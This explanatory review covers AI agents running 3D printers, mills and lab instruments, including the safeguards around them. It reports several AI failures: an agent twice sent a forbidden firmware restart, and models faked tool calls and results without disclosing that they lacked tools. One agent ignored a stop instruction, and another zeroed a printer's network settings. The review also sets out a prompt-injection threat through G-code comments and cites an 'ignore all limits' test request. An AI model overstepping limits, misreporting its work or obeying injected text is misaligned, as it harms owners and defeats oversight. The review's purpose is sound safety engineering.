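The delay hardly matters if the agent changes the settings between prints. Samani and Atkeson (2026) do this with filament printing in *Programming Manufacturing Robots with Imperfect AI*. They note that settings from a general chatbot can produce a complete print but do not reliably meet a specific goal. Their system uses a language model to tune the settings using evidence from earlier prints, within a loop that limits what the model decides.

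In *AI Agentic Selective Laser Sintering Process Optimization*, Pak, Alvarado and Barati Farimani (2026) applied the idea to an Inova Mk1, a nylon powder printer they assembled from a kit. The group includes two of the three researchers behind LLM-3D Print. Their agent runs on Claude Fable, an Anthropic model from 2026. The agent looks up earlier builds and their test results, then proposes settings such as the laser energy and the temperature of the powder surface. The user sees the proposed settings and the model's reasoning before starting the build.

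After each build had cooled, often for more than eight hours, the researchers pulled and bent standard test pieces to measure their stiffness and strength. The first nylon the agent tuned was PA11 Onyx. The table compares the best test piece from each build with the powder manufacturer's published figures, in megapascals (MPa).

| Property | Build 1 | Build 2 | Build 3 | Build 4 | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
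| Stiffness when pulled | 934 | 827 | 1,323 | 1,571 | 1,680 |
| Strength when pulled | 15.7 | 16.6 | 22.1 | 36.3 | 55 |
| Strength when bent | not tested | 16.6 | 31.3 | 42.5 | 54.2 |

Pak and colleagues describe the final properties as comparable to the manufacturer's published values. This is fair for stiffness, which reached 94% of the published value in the best piece. That piece's tensile strength reached only 66%, which would matter a great deal for a part under load. The manufacturer intends this nylon for printers filled with nitrogen, so the agent may not have caused the shortfall.

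The agent reached these numbers by trial and error, much as a person would. The first build warped so badly that only three pieces were usable. For the second, the agent reduced both the laser energy and the overlap between laser passes, and the stiffness fell. It then restored the overlap and got a much better result.

With the second nylon, a blend of two powders, the strength of the best piece rose from 14.4 to 35.2 and then to 44.4 MPa over three builds. The final value falls between the published strengths of the two ingredients, 38 and 47 MPa. The first build ended early because the printer ran out of powder, which left seven pieces to test. Ordinary software could prevent this by comparing the volume of the build with the powder on hand.

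Reporting the best piece also hides differences between parts in the same build. Parts from one side of the printer were consistently stiffer than parts from the other, probably because the surface heated unevenly. In the third PA11 build, one piece broke before the test began. The agent's last change to the blend made the results more even but did not remove the difference between the two sides. The weakest piece would be a more useful measure for safety, because the strength of the best piece is of little benefit to a customer who receives a part from the weak side.

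It is also hard to tell whether the agent found these settings faster than a person would have. The researchers needed more than a dozen builds to tune an earlier nylon by hand, while the agent needed four and three. But they were calibrating a newly built machine at the time, and the agent could later learn from their results. A fair comparison would give an experienced operator the same records, powder and number of builds.

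The agent also has tools that can change the surface temperature, laser energy and powder spreading during a build, but Pak and colleagues report no test of these tools. If the agent used them, the person who approved the starting settings would not know which settings the part was made with unless the software recorded every change.

### AgentAM takes its numbers from simulations

Metal powder printing leaves less room for trial and error, because builds are expensive and a hidden pore can cause a part to break in service. *AgentAM* (Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani, 2026) therefore connects Claude Opus 4.5 to conventional software that predicts what the laser will do to a common stainless steel. The user asks a question in plain language, and the model calls the software with the laser power and speed. The researchers fitted the prediction formulas to 279 simulations of a laser melting a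 single line and made no physical parts.

The software estimates the size of the melt pool, the small puddle of liquid metal under the laser, and applies three tests in order:

```
depth / width > 1.25             → "keyhole": pool too deep, may trap pores
depth < 137 micrometres          → "lack of fusion": pool too shallow to bond
2.35 < length / width < 3.7      → "balling": pool may break up into beads
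otherwise                        → "good"
```

At 400 watts and 300 mm a second, for example, the predicted melt pool is 442 micrometres deep and 251 wide. Its depth-to-width ratio is 1.76, so the software warns of a keyhole. At 300 watts and 1,200 mm a second, the predicted pool is only 92 micrometres deep, too shallow to reach through the layer of powder.

These labels depend on the limits the researchers chose. When they lowered the keyhole limit from 1.25 to 1.0, only 6% of the tested range still counted as good, compared with 29% when they raised it to 1.5. They say the limit must be calibrated with real builds before the results are used in production.

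Asking for the best settings can also produce fragile ones. When the software searched for the least spatter (droplets that fly out of the melt pool and contaminate later layers) with no other limits, it chose 160 watts and 349 mm a second. At those settings the pool is less than 7 micrometres deeper than the minimum, so a small drop in laser power could leave the layers unbonded. A second search, which kept a margin from every limit, chose 184 watts and 411 mm a second, which produce about 40% more spatter. Over 17 such requests, the typical chance of staying in the good region rose from 72% to 91% when the researchers allowed for 2% variation in the machine and for errors in the formulas.

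The study's test of the language model, which repeated 145 requests five times each, is its most useful part for other machines. In 320 of 325 runs that called for a simple prediction, Claude gave the software the right power and speed. Its mistakes were ones a person could make. It once read "350 - 100 watts" as a range instead of a subtraction, and it sometimes turned "a bit over a meter a second" into exactly one metre a second. It never misquoted a predicted spatter value or defect label that the software returned.

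If a user requested a power or speed outside the simulated range, the software used the nearest permitted value and flagged the change, but did not return the range itself. In 8 of 50 such runs, Claude invented a wrong range, such as 160–240 watts instead of 160–430. When the researchers added the range to the software's reply and repeated the test, all 50 answers were correct. Designers of printer and CNC agents could copy this simple fix by having tools include the limit that applied whenever they change or reject a number.

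Claude did worst on ambiguous requests, asking for clarification or stating its assumption in only 68% of runs. When a user asked whether a certain laser energy was "safe", it said yes without explaining what it meant by safe. Two other instances of Claude graded these answers, so the exact percentage is somewhat uncertain.

The researchers then removed the tools but kept the instructions that mentioned them. In 80% of 725 runs, Claude wrote an imitation tool call as ordinary text, and in some of these it also made up the result. It never told the user that it lacked access to the tools. With a neutral prompt, the imitation calls disappeared, but 90% of answers to prediction requests still contained numbers or verdicts not based on any model. Explicitly telling Claude to admit that it had no model helped, but most answers still gave an estimate.

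Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani added a fixed filter that blocks such answers when no tool has returned a result. It caught every imitation call and did not flag any of the 29 legitimate answers that needed no tool. Under the neutral prompt, however, even an expanded version caught only 62% of the unsupported answers.

If the connection drops while an agent is adjusting a running print, the model might report that it cooled the nozzle to 200 °C when no command had reached the printer. Software can catch this by reading the temperature back from the machine and comparing it with the requested value before the next layer starts.

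## What is known about agents running machines outside the laboratory?

Hobbyists let general-purpose agents slice models and start prints at home, sometimes with no approval step after the first request. Machine shops seem more cautious. In interviews and trade articles from 2026, agents mostly draft documents and suggestions, and a person makes the decision. The few recorded incidents on printers involve lost prints, not fires or injuries, but nobody knows how many jobs agents have run, so the incidents are weak evidence of how safe the agents are.

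### Agents with a printer at home

Most hobby projects use a "skill", a set of instructions and small programs that a general-purpose agent loads for a particular job. The same agent may also answer its owner's email. *AI Agent 3D Printing Project Shows Automated Printer Control* (Stevenson, 2026) describes a free skill that João Silva wrote so that an agent called Hermes could run the Flashforge Adventurer AD5X, a filament printer. The skill slices a model with OrcaSlicer, corrects known faults in Flashforge G-code, uploads the file and starts the print over the network. It also tracks which spools are on the printer, which could prevent a mix-up between PLA and ABS if the record is accurate.

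In Stevenson's example, an owner who is away from home messages the agent to print three more copies of a sculpture. The article mentions no step in which the owner approves the sliced file or confirms that the bed is empty.

A larger project is *text-to-cad*, a free set of skills for Claude Code, Codex and other agents. According to earthtojake, the agent writes each part as a Python script, and conventional software builds the 3D model. OrcaSlicer then produces the G-code using the owner's printer presets. This avoids many invented settings, because the language model neither writes the G-code nor has to supply the temperatures. Another skill sends the job to a Bambu Lab printer through one of the manufacturer's apps. For CNC work, text-to-cad reviews the design and connects to outside fabrication services, so the agent does not drive a mill itself.

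Other projects give agents more direct control. *Flashforge 3D Print*, a skill for the agent program OpenClaw listed in the ClawHub registry, offers commands for temperature and movement as well as print jobs. *Bambu Studio AI*, by heyixuan2, sets out a longer workflow with previews before the print starts.

| Project | What the agent can do | What a person confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Silva's Hermes skill | Slice a model, correct the G-code, upload it and start the print | The original request; Stevenson mentions no later approval |
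| earthtojake's text-to-cad | Design a part, check it, slice it and send the job | The project's summary lists no approval step, but the job passes through a Bambu Lab app |
| heyixuan2's Bambu Studio AI | Find or generate a model, slice it, print it and monitor the print | Two previews, then a "Confirm" step before printing |
| ClawHub's Flashforge skill | Start, pause and stop prints, set temperatures and home the axes | The registry advises users to review the skill before using it |

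The "Confirm" step in Bambu Studio AI is in the agent's written instructions. The agent could skip it unless the software also enforces it. A stronger safeguard would be a separate program that holds the job until the owner presses a button the agent cannot operate.

### A written rule that failed twice

In *Six layers of defence for an AI agent over a 3D printer*, printer owner Trailor describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with three printers that run Klipper, the firmware in Jadhav and colleagues' experiments. At first, the only safeguard was a written rule, "never restart during a print," which the agent loaded at the start of every session. Twice, while trying to recover from an error, the agent sent the restart anyway. Trailor lost prints and now has six layers of protection, each added after an earlier one failed.

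LLM-3D Print's early shutdowns were a similar problem. Restarting is a common remedy for stuck software, so a model may have learned to try it when nothing else works. An allowlist that omits the restart command, like the one Jadhav and colleagues adopted, is more reliable than telling the agent not to use it. Trailor does not give the total number of sessions, so the failure rate is unknown.

Some projects give agents a large set of tools instead of a short allowlist. *Kiln*, by codeofaxel, lists 544 tools that let agents find designs, slice them, queue jobs and manage several printers. Its announcement describes this control as safe. Every tool that can heat or move something needs suitable limits, but a large number of tools does not by itself make a system dangerous, since many may only read data.

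### What machine shops hand over

In the trade article *AI Agents On the Machine Shop Floor*, Panchal (2026) recommends a narrower role for agents. They would draft price quotes, propose schedule changes and fill in quality paperwork. People would approve the prices and production priorities, and qualified staff would decide whether a part passes inspection. Panchal also recommends starting with one repetitive, easily checked task and running the agent alongside the existing process.

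None of these tasks involves starting a spindle. The riskiest is probably the quality paperwork, because a wrong measurement in a report could let a weak part reach a customer. The article is a software vendor's advice, not a survey of what shops do.

Programming brings the agent closer to running the machine. *The Future of Machining* (Brooks, 2026) describes generative and agentic AI as "becoming foundational" to the next generation of programming expertise, but this is a view of where the trade is heading and doesn't measure how many shops have adopted it. CloudNC's *Can I use ChatGPT for generating G-code?* advises programmers not to run AI-written code unless they have reviewed and validated it in their usual way. CloudNC sells machining software and so has a commercial reason to recommend conventional software, but the advice is sound. The article also warns that ChatGPT lacks details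 of a shop's machine, tools and safe positions unless the user provides them.

Beginners are already using AI to write code for mills. In *Crazy characters in code after import from another document (Word or eq.)*, a March 2026 post on the LinuxCNC forum, CNC newcomer Badger1875 (2026) asked about strange characters in a warm-up program written with AI. The title suggests that the characters may have come from copying the text between programs, not from the AI. The controller would probably reject such characters, but it might accept a valid command to move to the wrong place.

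*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a company trial in a related field, industrial robotics, in which an agent did not help robot programmers finish tasks faster or write programs that worked better. Experience with AI mattered more than experience with robots for using the agent successfully. If the same is true of machine tools, the person who gets the most code out of an agent may not be the one best able to spot a dangerous move.

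### What companies want before they trust an agent

An MIT study by Edwards, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Engineering and Manufacturing*, covers 33 interviews at 28 companies. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani, who built the metal-printing agent AgentAM, cite it when they write that more than 30 companies put reliability, verification and auditability ahead of model capability. Their company count is too high, and the study does not rank these factors numerically.

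The study calls reliability, verification and auditability central requirements. The obstacles it treats as more important than model capability, however, are scattered data, security rules and old software that agents cannot easily connect to. Still, nearly every interviewee stressed that a capable model cannot make up for a lack of trust and traceability. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani's summary therefore broadly reflects the interviews, but it makes them sound like a survey that measured how people ranked their priorities.

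The interviews also contain little about machine tools. Of the 14 small and medium-sized firms, five make circuit boards or assemble electronics. Only one, Alloy Specialties, specialises in machined parts, and only one, Inkbit, specialises in 3D printing. The researchers found some participants through referrals, so the companies may not be typical.

Most of the companies kept agents within narrow workflows and had people check the results, rather than using fully autonomous agents. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) found a similar pattern in software development. It draws on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies and places their everyday use of agents at levels 1 to 3 of a six-level scale, though four of the companies were experimenting with more advanced uses. Machining errors are often harder to undo than software errors because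 metal cannot be put back once it is cut away.

Several of the manufacturers' demands would help with the errors described in earlier sections. Edwards and colleagues report that companies want logs of an agent's output, tool actions they can replay, and a list of exactly what changed in a file. Such a list would have shown, before anyone cut metal, that the pocket and tool-length commands were missing from the milling program ChatGPT rewrote in the Cluj-Napoca study.

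Some engineers want more than a log; one at a defence robotics company wanted to trace a malfunction to the exact line of code that caused it. A record of tool calls can show which command moved the machine, but not why the model issued it. The model may also respond to the same request with a different command next time, which makes the fault harder to reproduce.

An engineering manager at a defence contractor applied the same checkpoints to AI decisions as to human ones. This is practical, but reviewers learn to look for the mistakes people make. A programmer asked to speed up a job is unlikely to delete a pocket, so a reviewer might not check for a missing one. Edwards and colleagues add that companies may need extra checks for AI-generated work as its volume grows.

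Security rules prevent many companies that handle defence work from sending designs to a cloud service, so they look for models that run on their own computers. In *MillBill*, the open model that such a company could run did badly when it wrote the G-code itself and well when conventional software calculated the coordinates. A company that must keep its data in-house would therefore have good reason to generate G-code with its CAM software.

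### Why there are so few recorded accidents

Trailor's lost prints are the clearest recorded harm from an agent running a workshop machine outside a laboratory. Incidents with other equipment and software involved related failures, but they can't be used to estimate accident rates on printers or mills.

*I let AI fix my printer*, by onlydole, describes an owner asking Claude to deal with a toner warning on an office paper printer. Claude found settings it could change and set them to zero, but they controlled the network and other system functions, so the printer lost its Wi-Fi connection. The toner counter could only be reset with buttons on the machine. An agent that tries unfamiliar commands on a 3D printer could do more damage, especially as many printer commands are undocumented.

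OpenClaw, the agent program with the Flashforge skill, has also repeated an action uncontrollably. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that it sent a software engineer and his wife more than 500 messages after he gave it access to iMessage. If an agent repeated a print job, the printer would run into the finished part on the second attempt.

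The shortage of serious incidents is encouraging only if agents have run many jobs. Suppose each job has the same small chance p of causing a fire, and n jobs have passed without one. Statisticians can estimate the highest plausible value of p by asking when a run of n safe jobs would have only a 5% chance of happening:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p ≈ 3 / n
```

After 1,000 jobs without a fire, the risk of fire could still be as high as about 1 in 333 per job, or roughly one fire a year for someone who prints once a day. Ruling out a risk above 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 jobs without a fire. Nobody has published how many jobs agents have run, so no such upper limit can be calculated for agents.

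Most of these uses are also new. The registry page *bambu labs* (Claude Marketplaces, 2026) first listed text-to-cad's printing skill on 14 July 2026. earthtojake's project has 24,691 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, but people can star a project out of interest without connecting a printer to it.

Public reports are also weak evidence of how often agents fail. A hobbyist who loses a print can start again without telling anyone, and may not suspect the agent because prints often fail anyway. A company may not want customers to know that its software ruined a part. But people are more likely to write about a strange failure than an ordinary successful print, so a handful of stories cannot show that agents are especially dangerous.

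### When Bambu Lab printers started on their own

A fault in August 2023 shows how automatic printing can go wrong without a language model. According to *Bambu Lab's 3D Printer Glitch Results in Unwanted Nocturnal Creations* (2023), some owners found on the morning of 15 August that their printers had run overnight without their knowledge. The company's cloud service had had two short outages, and delayed jobs had reached the printers later.

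Notebookcheck explains that some users had sent a job several times because they received no confirmation. The server later released all these jobs without checking whether an object was already on the bed. Some printers began printing a second copy on top of a finished one, and Futurism's *Dissent of the Machines* reports damage to nozzles and printing surfaces.

This could have happened even with error-free G-code, because a file that prints correctly on an empty bed can drive the nozzle into a part left there by the previous job. Checking the file in advance, as LLM-ADAM does, would not have prevented the damage.

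An agent could cause the same fault on a smaller scale. If it sends a job and the connection drops before the printer replies, it may treat the job as failed and send it again. Ordinary software can prevent this by giving each job a unique number and an expiry time, so that the printer refuses duplicates and late jobs. The printer would still need a way to check that the bed was clear. Bambu Lab promised to add a check that the owner had removed the last print, along with continuous monitoring of heated parts that would shut off the heaters after an error. Silva's absent owner, who wants three more copies, needs the same bed check.

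The fault also affected many owners on the same night. A bad update to a popular skill or model could affect many workshops at once, whereas one operator's mistake normally affects only one.

### Files written to cause harm

Nobody in the examples so far intended any damage. Rossel and colleagues studied deliberate attacks on printers and found that an attacker may need very little access, whereas earlier research had mostly assumed that the attacker had complete control of the G-code file.

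| Access the attacker has | Possible consequences |
|---|---|
| Brief use of a shared printer before the victim | Theft of the next user's design, lasting wrong settings, a locked or damaged printer |
| Influence over the slicer's settings, for example through a shared project file | Interrupted prints, wrong temperatures |
| A connection to the printer during a job | Hidden gaps, shifted layers, too much or too little plastic |
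| Full control of the file | Any of these, plus changes to the part's internal structure or printing angle |

Of the 278 potentially harmful commands, 92 could reveal information, 140 could interrupt or disable the printer, and 80 could alter the part, with some commands in more than one group. The researchers tested attacks on four printers and four control boards with their default settings. They extracted information from six of the eight devices, and every printer they tested would drive its nozzle into a part it had already printed.

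Some built-in protections worked. One Creality printer would not heat its nozzle above 260 °C, while a Prusa accepted a higher target but stopped heating when it reached the limit. The Ultimaker resisted the most attacks, which the researchers attribute to a design that grants only the access each task requires. They avoided tests that might have destroyed hardware, so they did not fully demonstrate every kind of damage.

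The underlying problem is that a G-code file can contain both commands that shape a part and commands that reconfigure the printer, and the printer runs both with the same privileges. A language model has a similar weakness because it receives both its owner's request and the contents of a downloaded file as text, and may treat a sentence in the file as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

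A printer's controller ignores comments in G-code, but an agent may read them, along with the description on the page where it found the model. An attacker who hid instructions in this text would need no access to the printer, the slicer or the network, as long as the agent opened the file. The possible damage would depend on what the agent could access. An agent with access to a printer and an email account could leak private messages as well as ruin a print. Rossel and colleagues did not test agents, so the likelihood of such an attack on a printer remains unknown.

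Removing every comment from a file before the agent reads it would block instructions hidden in comments, but it would also remove the settings that slicers often store there and that systems such as LLM-ADAM need. A filter could instead keep only recognised setting names with values in the expected format. Web pages and project descriptions would need a different approach because their useful content is ordinary prose.

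Skills raise the same problem because they are also instructions written by strangers. ClawHub's automatic scan flagged the Flashforge skill for "sensitive or high-impact capabilities", but any useful printer skill must be able to heat and move the machine, so the flag does not show that the skill is malicious. If harmless printer skills trigger the same warning as harmful ones, users still have to read the code to tell them apart.

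## Can fixed limits stop a dangerous command?

Fixed limits in software reliably stop the dangerous commands their designers expected, such as a temperature above a printer's maximum. They do not stop a command that is within every limit but wrong for the material, or a series of small changes that add up to a crash. Asking a person to approve each command helps less than it seems, because people soon approve almost everything. Most of the systems below run scientific instruments or make circuit boards, so their results apply to 3D printers and machine tools only by analogy.

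### One command and seven checks

Suppose an agent is watching a print in PLA, sees gaps between the layers and requests a nozzle temperature of 290 °C. That is about 90 degrees above normal, hot enough for the plastic to start breaking down, which can block the nozzle and give off fumes. The printer can reach 300 °C because its owner also uses it for tougher plastics. Seven checks could stand between the request and the heater:

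| Check | Example it would refuse | Why it may accept 290 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | A firmware restart | Setting the nozzle temperature is a permitted command |
| Type and unit | "Hot", or a number without a unit | 290 is a number, in degrees Celsius |
| Range | 2,900 °C | The printer's maximum is 300 °C |
| Machine state | Homing the axes in the middle of a print | The printer is running normally |
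| Human approval | Anything the person recognises as wrong | The person may not remember which plastic is loaded |
| Controller limit | A target above the firmware's maximum | The firmware has the same 300 °C maximum |
| Hardware interlock | More heating after a thermal cut-out trips | The nozzle stays below the cut-out temperature |

Only the person has a chance of stopping this command, except on the Creality printer that Rossel and colleagues found to be capped at 260 °C. That printer's controller would also have rejected it, but only by luck, because the cap protects the printer, not the plastic.

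The checks still catch many other errors, and an allowlist protects best when it is short. OctoEverywhere's *MCP Server For 3D Printing* describes a service that lets an agent pause, cancel and resume a print, and lets the owner switch off even those commands. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to software tools.) By contrast, the software directory Glama lists a connector for Klipper printers with more than 100 tools, one of which runs any G-code command. An agent can use that tool to send any command the other tools leave out, so their limits are almost irrelevant.

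The clearest design for checking types and ranges comes from electron microscopy. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026) describes a system in which every tool has a schema that lists its inputs and the type, unit and permitted range of each. Software checks each request against the schema before anything reaches the microscope. When a user told the agent to tilt the sample stage to 95°, the software rejected the request because the limit was 80°, and the agent reported this and suggested a smaller angle. The researchers ran this and all the paper's other tests on a simulated microscope.

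They call the result "bounded execution" and explicitly distinguish it from safety. The schema is the lowest of four levels in their design, below hardware interlocks, operator approval, and the facility's policies on who may do what. A command can pass the schema and still be dangerous. For example, a tilt of 75° would pass even if that day's sample holder hit something at 40°. Mixed-up units can also get through. Naming an input "alpha_deg", as the researchers do, makes a mix-up less likely, but if a model sends the number 2 to a mill, a type check can't determine whether the value was meant in millimetres or inches.

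Du, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *EAA*, put similar range checks on the motors of an X-ray microscope at Argonne National Laboratory in the US. If the agent requests a position that is out of range, the software sends it an error message so that it can correct the request. GPT-5 used the system to focus the real microscope and find a small feature on a sample, but the researchers did not test the checks with bad commands.

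An error message that states the limit may lead an agent to choose the nearest permitted value. If the agent requests 310 °C and the error message gives the maximum as 300 °C, the agent may then request 300 °C, which is even worse for PLA than 290 °C.

### Why an instruction is weaker than code

A designer could instead write the limit into the model's prompt, but the model would then have to apply it each time while also handling the user's request, the latest error message and everything else in its input. A limit in code is checked on every request the model sends through that code, whatever task the model is working on.

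After the agent running Trailor's printers had twice broken the written rule against restarts, Trailor wrote a script that Claude Code runs before each tool call. If a print is in progress, the script allows only a short list of commands, such as changing the fan speed or setting the print speed to between 50% and 150% of normal. If the printer does not respond, its state is unknown and the script blocks the command. Blocking is the right default for most commands, but not for one that switches off a heater.

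Something similar happened on a machine for coating glass. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write the programs for a sputtering system, which knocks atoms off a solid target so that they settle on the glass in layers a few nanometres thick. The operator had once left the control software in local mode, which blocks remote uploads, and the software refused three uploads from the agent. The block held, but the agent did not follow its instruction to stop in that situation and kept checking whether remote mode had come back.

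Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *APEXA*, measured the effect. APEXA is an agent at Argonne that processes X-ray data and can also move the motors that position equipment. Before a motor moves, ordinary code makes five checks:

1. The target is within the motor's permitted range.
2. The motor has not reached a limit switch.
3. The move does not cover more than half of the motor's range.
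4. The speed is permitted.
5. A continuous movement does not last too long.

The researchers wrote 50 requests that the system should refuse, including one to ignore all limits and move to position 999. They gave each request to Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini, for a total of 200 trials. Fifteen trials (7.5%) produced a forbidden command when the rules were only in the prompt, including at least one trial from each model. No trial produced a forbidden command when the rules were in code.

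### What 0 in 200 means

This result does not estimate the failure rate in real use. The 3 / n formula in the previous section would put the highest plausible risk at 1.5%, but it works only if the jobs are a fair sample of real use. These were 50 chosen requests, each repeated with four models, and the code gives the same answer to the same command whichever model sends it. Tripathi and colleagues describe the zero as true "by construction".

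The test confirms that the five checks work on the errors they were written for, which is useful because safety code can have bugs. The test doesn't estimate how well the checks handle errors that nobody thought of. The checks also appear to treat each motor separately, so they might not prevent two motors from driving their equipment into each other while both stay within range. Because the motors were simulated, the test also excluded hardware faults such as a stuck switch or a slipping stage.

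The test also used only requests that should be refused, 50 in all, so software that refused everything would have scored just as well, even though it would be useless. A better test would include ordinary commands and count how many the checks block by mistake.

Penkov and colleagues report a test of this kind on a safety filter for a quantum-physics experiment. The filter's developers ran 1,932 attack scripts against it, along with 631 legitimate scripts that it should approve. It approved all the legitimate scripts, but the attacks showed that scripts could evade one stage of the filter. This result looks worse than 0 in 200, but the developers can learn more from it.

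The 15 failures also differ in seriousness. Nine were single moves across more than half the motor's range, four were targets outside the range, and the other two involved a planted instruction and a rapid move of several motors. A move outside the range can damage equipment, whereas a long move within it may be what the user needs. The comparison is good evidence that code enforces a rule more consistently than a prompt does, but it does not show that 7.5% of such requests would have caused harm.

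### Limits that follow the machine

Whether a command is dangerous can depend on what the printer is doing. G28, which sends the axes to their home position, is routine before a print but ruins one that is half finished. Checking the printer's state is therefore more useful than banning the command permanently, but the check is easy to get wrong. Trailor first planned to block G28 whenever the Klipper firmware reported that it was printing. Klipper reports this before it runs the start-up commands, so the rule would have blocked the homing that every print needs. The final version blocks G28 only if the printer is printing and has already homed all three axes.

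Trailor put this rule in the firmware, so it applies to the touchscreen and other programs as well as the agent. The script in Claude Code covers only commands that the agent sends through Claude Code. The firmware rule does not cover the firmware restart, because Klipper does not let owners override that command in this way. A program outside the firmware, such as the script, could read the state as "idle" just before a new print starts.

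*JARVIS* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026, University of Georgia) describes the most elaborate state checks. JARVIS is an agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 that designs, makes and tests circuit boards. A robot arm carries each board between a desktop printer that lays down conductive ink, a machine that places the components, and a test station. This setup is closer to a workshop than a microscope is, because the machines can hit one another and the printer's bed heats to 240 °C.

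Each machine has a keep-out box around it that the arm may not enter. The printer's box opens only while the printer reports that its carriage is parked in the tool-change position. The arm may reach into the placement machine only if no job is running, the head is parked, and its nozzles are raised and empty. These rules depend on accurate reports from the machines, so a faulty position sensor could open a box at the wrong time.

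The program switches the heater off if the bed gets too hot, if the temperature readings stop, or if the bed takes too long to warm up. The time limit on warming up covers a fault that a maximum temperature alone would miss. If the temperature sensor comes loose, it may keep reporting a cool bed while the heater runs at full power.

JARVIS also refuses any movement that depends on a value recorded as an assumption. Every fact in its records is labelled with its source, such as a measurement or a page in a manual. This protects directly against invented values if the labels are right, but the agent keeps the records itself and could mislabel an invented value.

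In its first full run, JARVIS completed all 42 steps in 2 hours and 39 minutes without human intervention. The board performed its main function but failed one of its acceptance tests. The run shows that the checks left JARVIS enough freedom to do the work. Zhou and colleagues did not report giving the system dangerous commands, so the run is weaker evidence that the checks would stop one.

### Who can change the limits?

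A limit is fixed only if the agent cannot change it. In JARVIS, the ink printer's own software will not print on a board whose unevenness exceeds a threshold. The agent raises this threshold after it has printed the traces, because they stand above the surface, and lowers it again for the next board. No person sets the values. The change is reasonable, and a wrong value would probably waste a board rather than hurt anyone. But the agent also wrote much of the code that drives the machines, and it works in the same set of files that holds their settings, so a mistaken edit could weaken a limit.

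The sputtering system's control software enforces limits separately from the agent's instructions. It offers 17 tools in three tiers. Tools in the lowest tier can only read the machine's state, those in the middle tier can also check, upload, start and abort programs, and those in the highest can command devices directly. The agent held a digital key for the middle tier, and rewriting its own instructions would not change that key. The software rechecks the key for each command, and the agent is subject to the same interlocks as the operators' control panels.

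Of the five systems, this one probably has the best arrangement for a workshop to copy, but the evidence for it is limited. Penkov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tried to break it on purpose, and Penkov owns the company that sells the control software.

Installing hobby software can undermine a well-designed safeguard. Glama's *MCP 3D Printer Server*, the documentation of a free connector for seven kinds of printer system, describes temperature limits that no tool call or G-code file can raise, because they come only from the server's configuration. But it also suggests that owners have their agent install and configure the server, using a prompt that contains an instruction not to turn off human confirmation unless the owner asks. The safeguard in code then depends on an instruction in a prompt, which is a weaker safeguard. An owner can avoid this by storing the configuration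 under an account that the agent cannot write to.

### When every check passes

To stop the agent from heating PLA to 290 °C, the software needs a limit for the material as well as one for the printer. It then applies the lower of the two:

```
permitted maximum = the lower of:
    printer's limit      300 °C
    PLA's limit          230 °C   (example value)
requested temperature    290 °C   → refuse
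```

Glama's documentation describes a server that makes this kind of check. The server refuses to heat the nozzle until the agent or the file names a material, and it rejects a print if they name different ones. According to the documentation, however, a declared material "cannot prove what spool is loaded". For Bambu Lab project files, the server compares the job with the printer's report of the loaded filament, which helps if that report is right. The developers have tested these checks mostly on simulated connections, with one run on a real printer.

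In the sputtering experiments, three errors got past a well-built set of limits. The system ran an entire program on an empty holder because the operator had forgotten to load the glass and no sensor could detect that it was missing. The agent used a deposition rate measured on very thin layers to time a much thicker one, which came out at about 13 nanometres instead of 19.7. A program that passed validation without any warnings produced mirrors whose repeating layers were 20% too thick, when the researchers' tolerance was 3%.

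These errors weren't dangerous, but any of them would have ruined the product. The researchers found them by measuring what the machine made. Given those measurements, the agent corrected its timings, and the next two mirrors were off by 2.26% and 0.79%. A workshop can likewise measure the first part before letting an agent make the rest of a batch.

A wrong label can defeat the checks in a way that is harder to notice. While preparing the experiments, Penkov found that the names of the argon and nitrogen valves were swapped in the configuration file. A program that opened the "argon" valve would have released nitrogen, even though the program was correct according to every document the agent could read. A tool table that lists the wrong diameter for a cutter would create the same kind of problem on a mill.

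Fixed limits also don't account for where the clamps are. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* points out that G-code that is right for the part can still cause a collision if somebody has moved the clamps.

Even when a command is harmless and permitted, the agent can wrongly conclude that it worked. The sputtering software accepted one incorrectly formatted command for a power supply, discarded it and recorded nothing, so the program that sent it would have treated the supply as on. A successful reply meant only that the software had accepted the request. Penkov and colleagues recommend reading the machine's state after every command.

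### Permitted steps, dangerous total

Most of these checks judge one command at a time. Suppose a printer's software lets an agent lower the nozzle by up to 0.05 mm per command, which is a sensible size for a fine adjustment. During the first layer the nozzle is 0.2 mm above the bed:

```
start             0.20 mm
after 1 command   0.15 mm
after 2 commands  0.10 mm
after 3 commands  0.05 mm
after 4 commands  0.00 mm   nozzle touches the bed
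after 5 commands −0.05 mm   nozzle presses into the bed
```

Each command is within the limit. An agent could plausibly send them, because the printing agent at Carnegie Mellon kept adjusting nozzle height when nothing was wrong with it. Trailor's list of permitted commands includes this adjustment and sets limits on speed and flow but not on height. Limiting the total change since the start of the print would solve the problem. If that limit were 0.1 mm, the software would refuse the third command.

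APEXA's rule against long moves has the same loophole. It blocks a single move across 60% of a motor's range, but two moves of 30% would each pass.

Some commands also have effects that don't appear in their text. On printers with Duet's firmware, selecting a tool heats it to the temperature stored for it. The command to change tools contains no temperature, so a range check has no value to test. Glama's documentation lists this as a known gap because the server cannot simply ban tool changes, which every kind of firmware uses.

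A missing command can also be dangerous. If an agent heats the nozzle and then loses its connection, the heater may stay on for hours at a temperature that was acceptable for a print. Kiln's documentation describes a background program that switches off heaters that have been on for 30 minutes with no print running. A timer like this is simple and works no matter how the heater was turned on.

Designers cannot test every sequence of commands, but a short allowlist leaves far fewer to check. A hundred commands can form 10,000 ordered pairs, counting repeats, while eight can form only 64, which a person could review in an afternoon.

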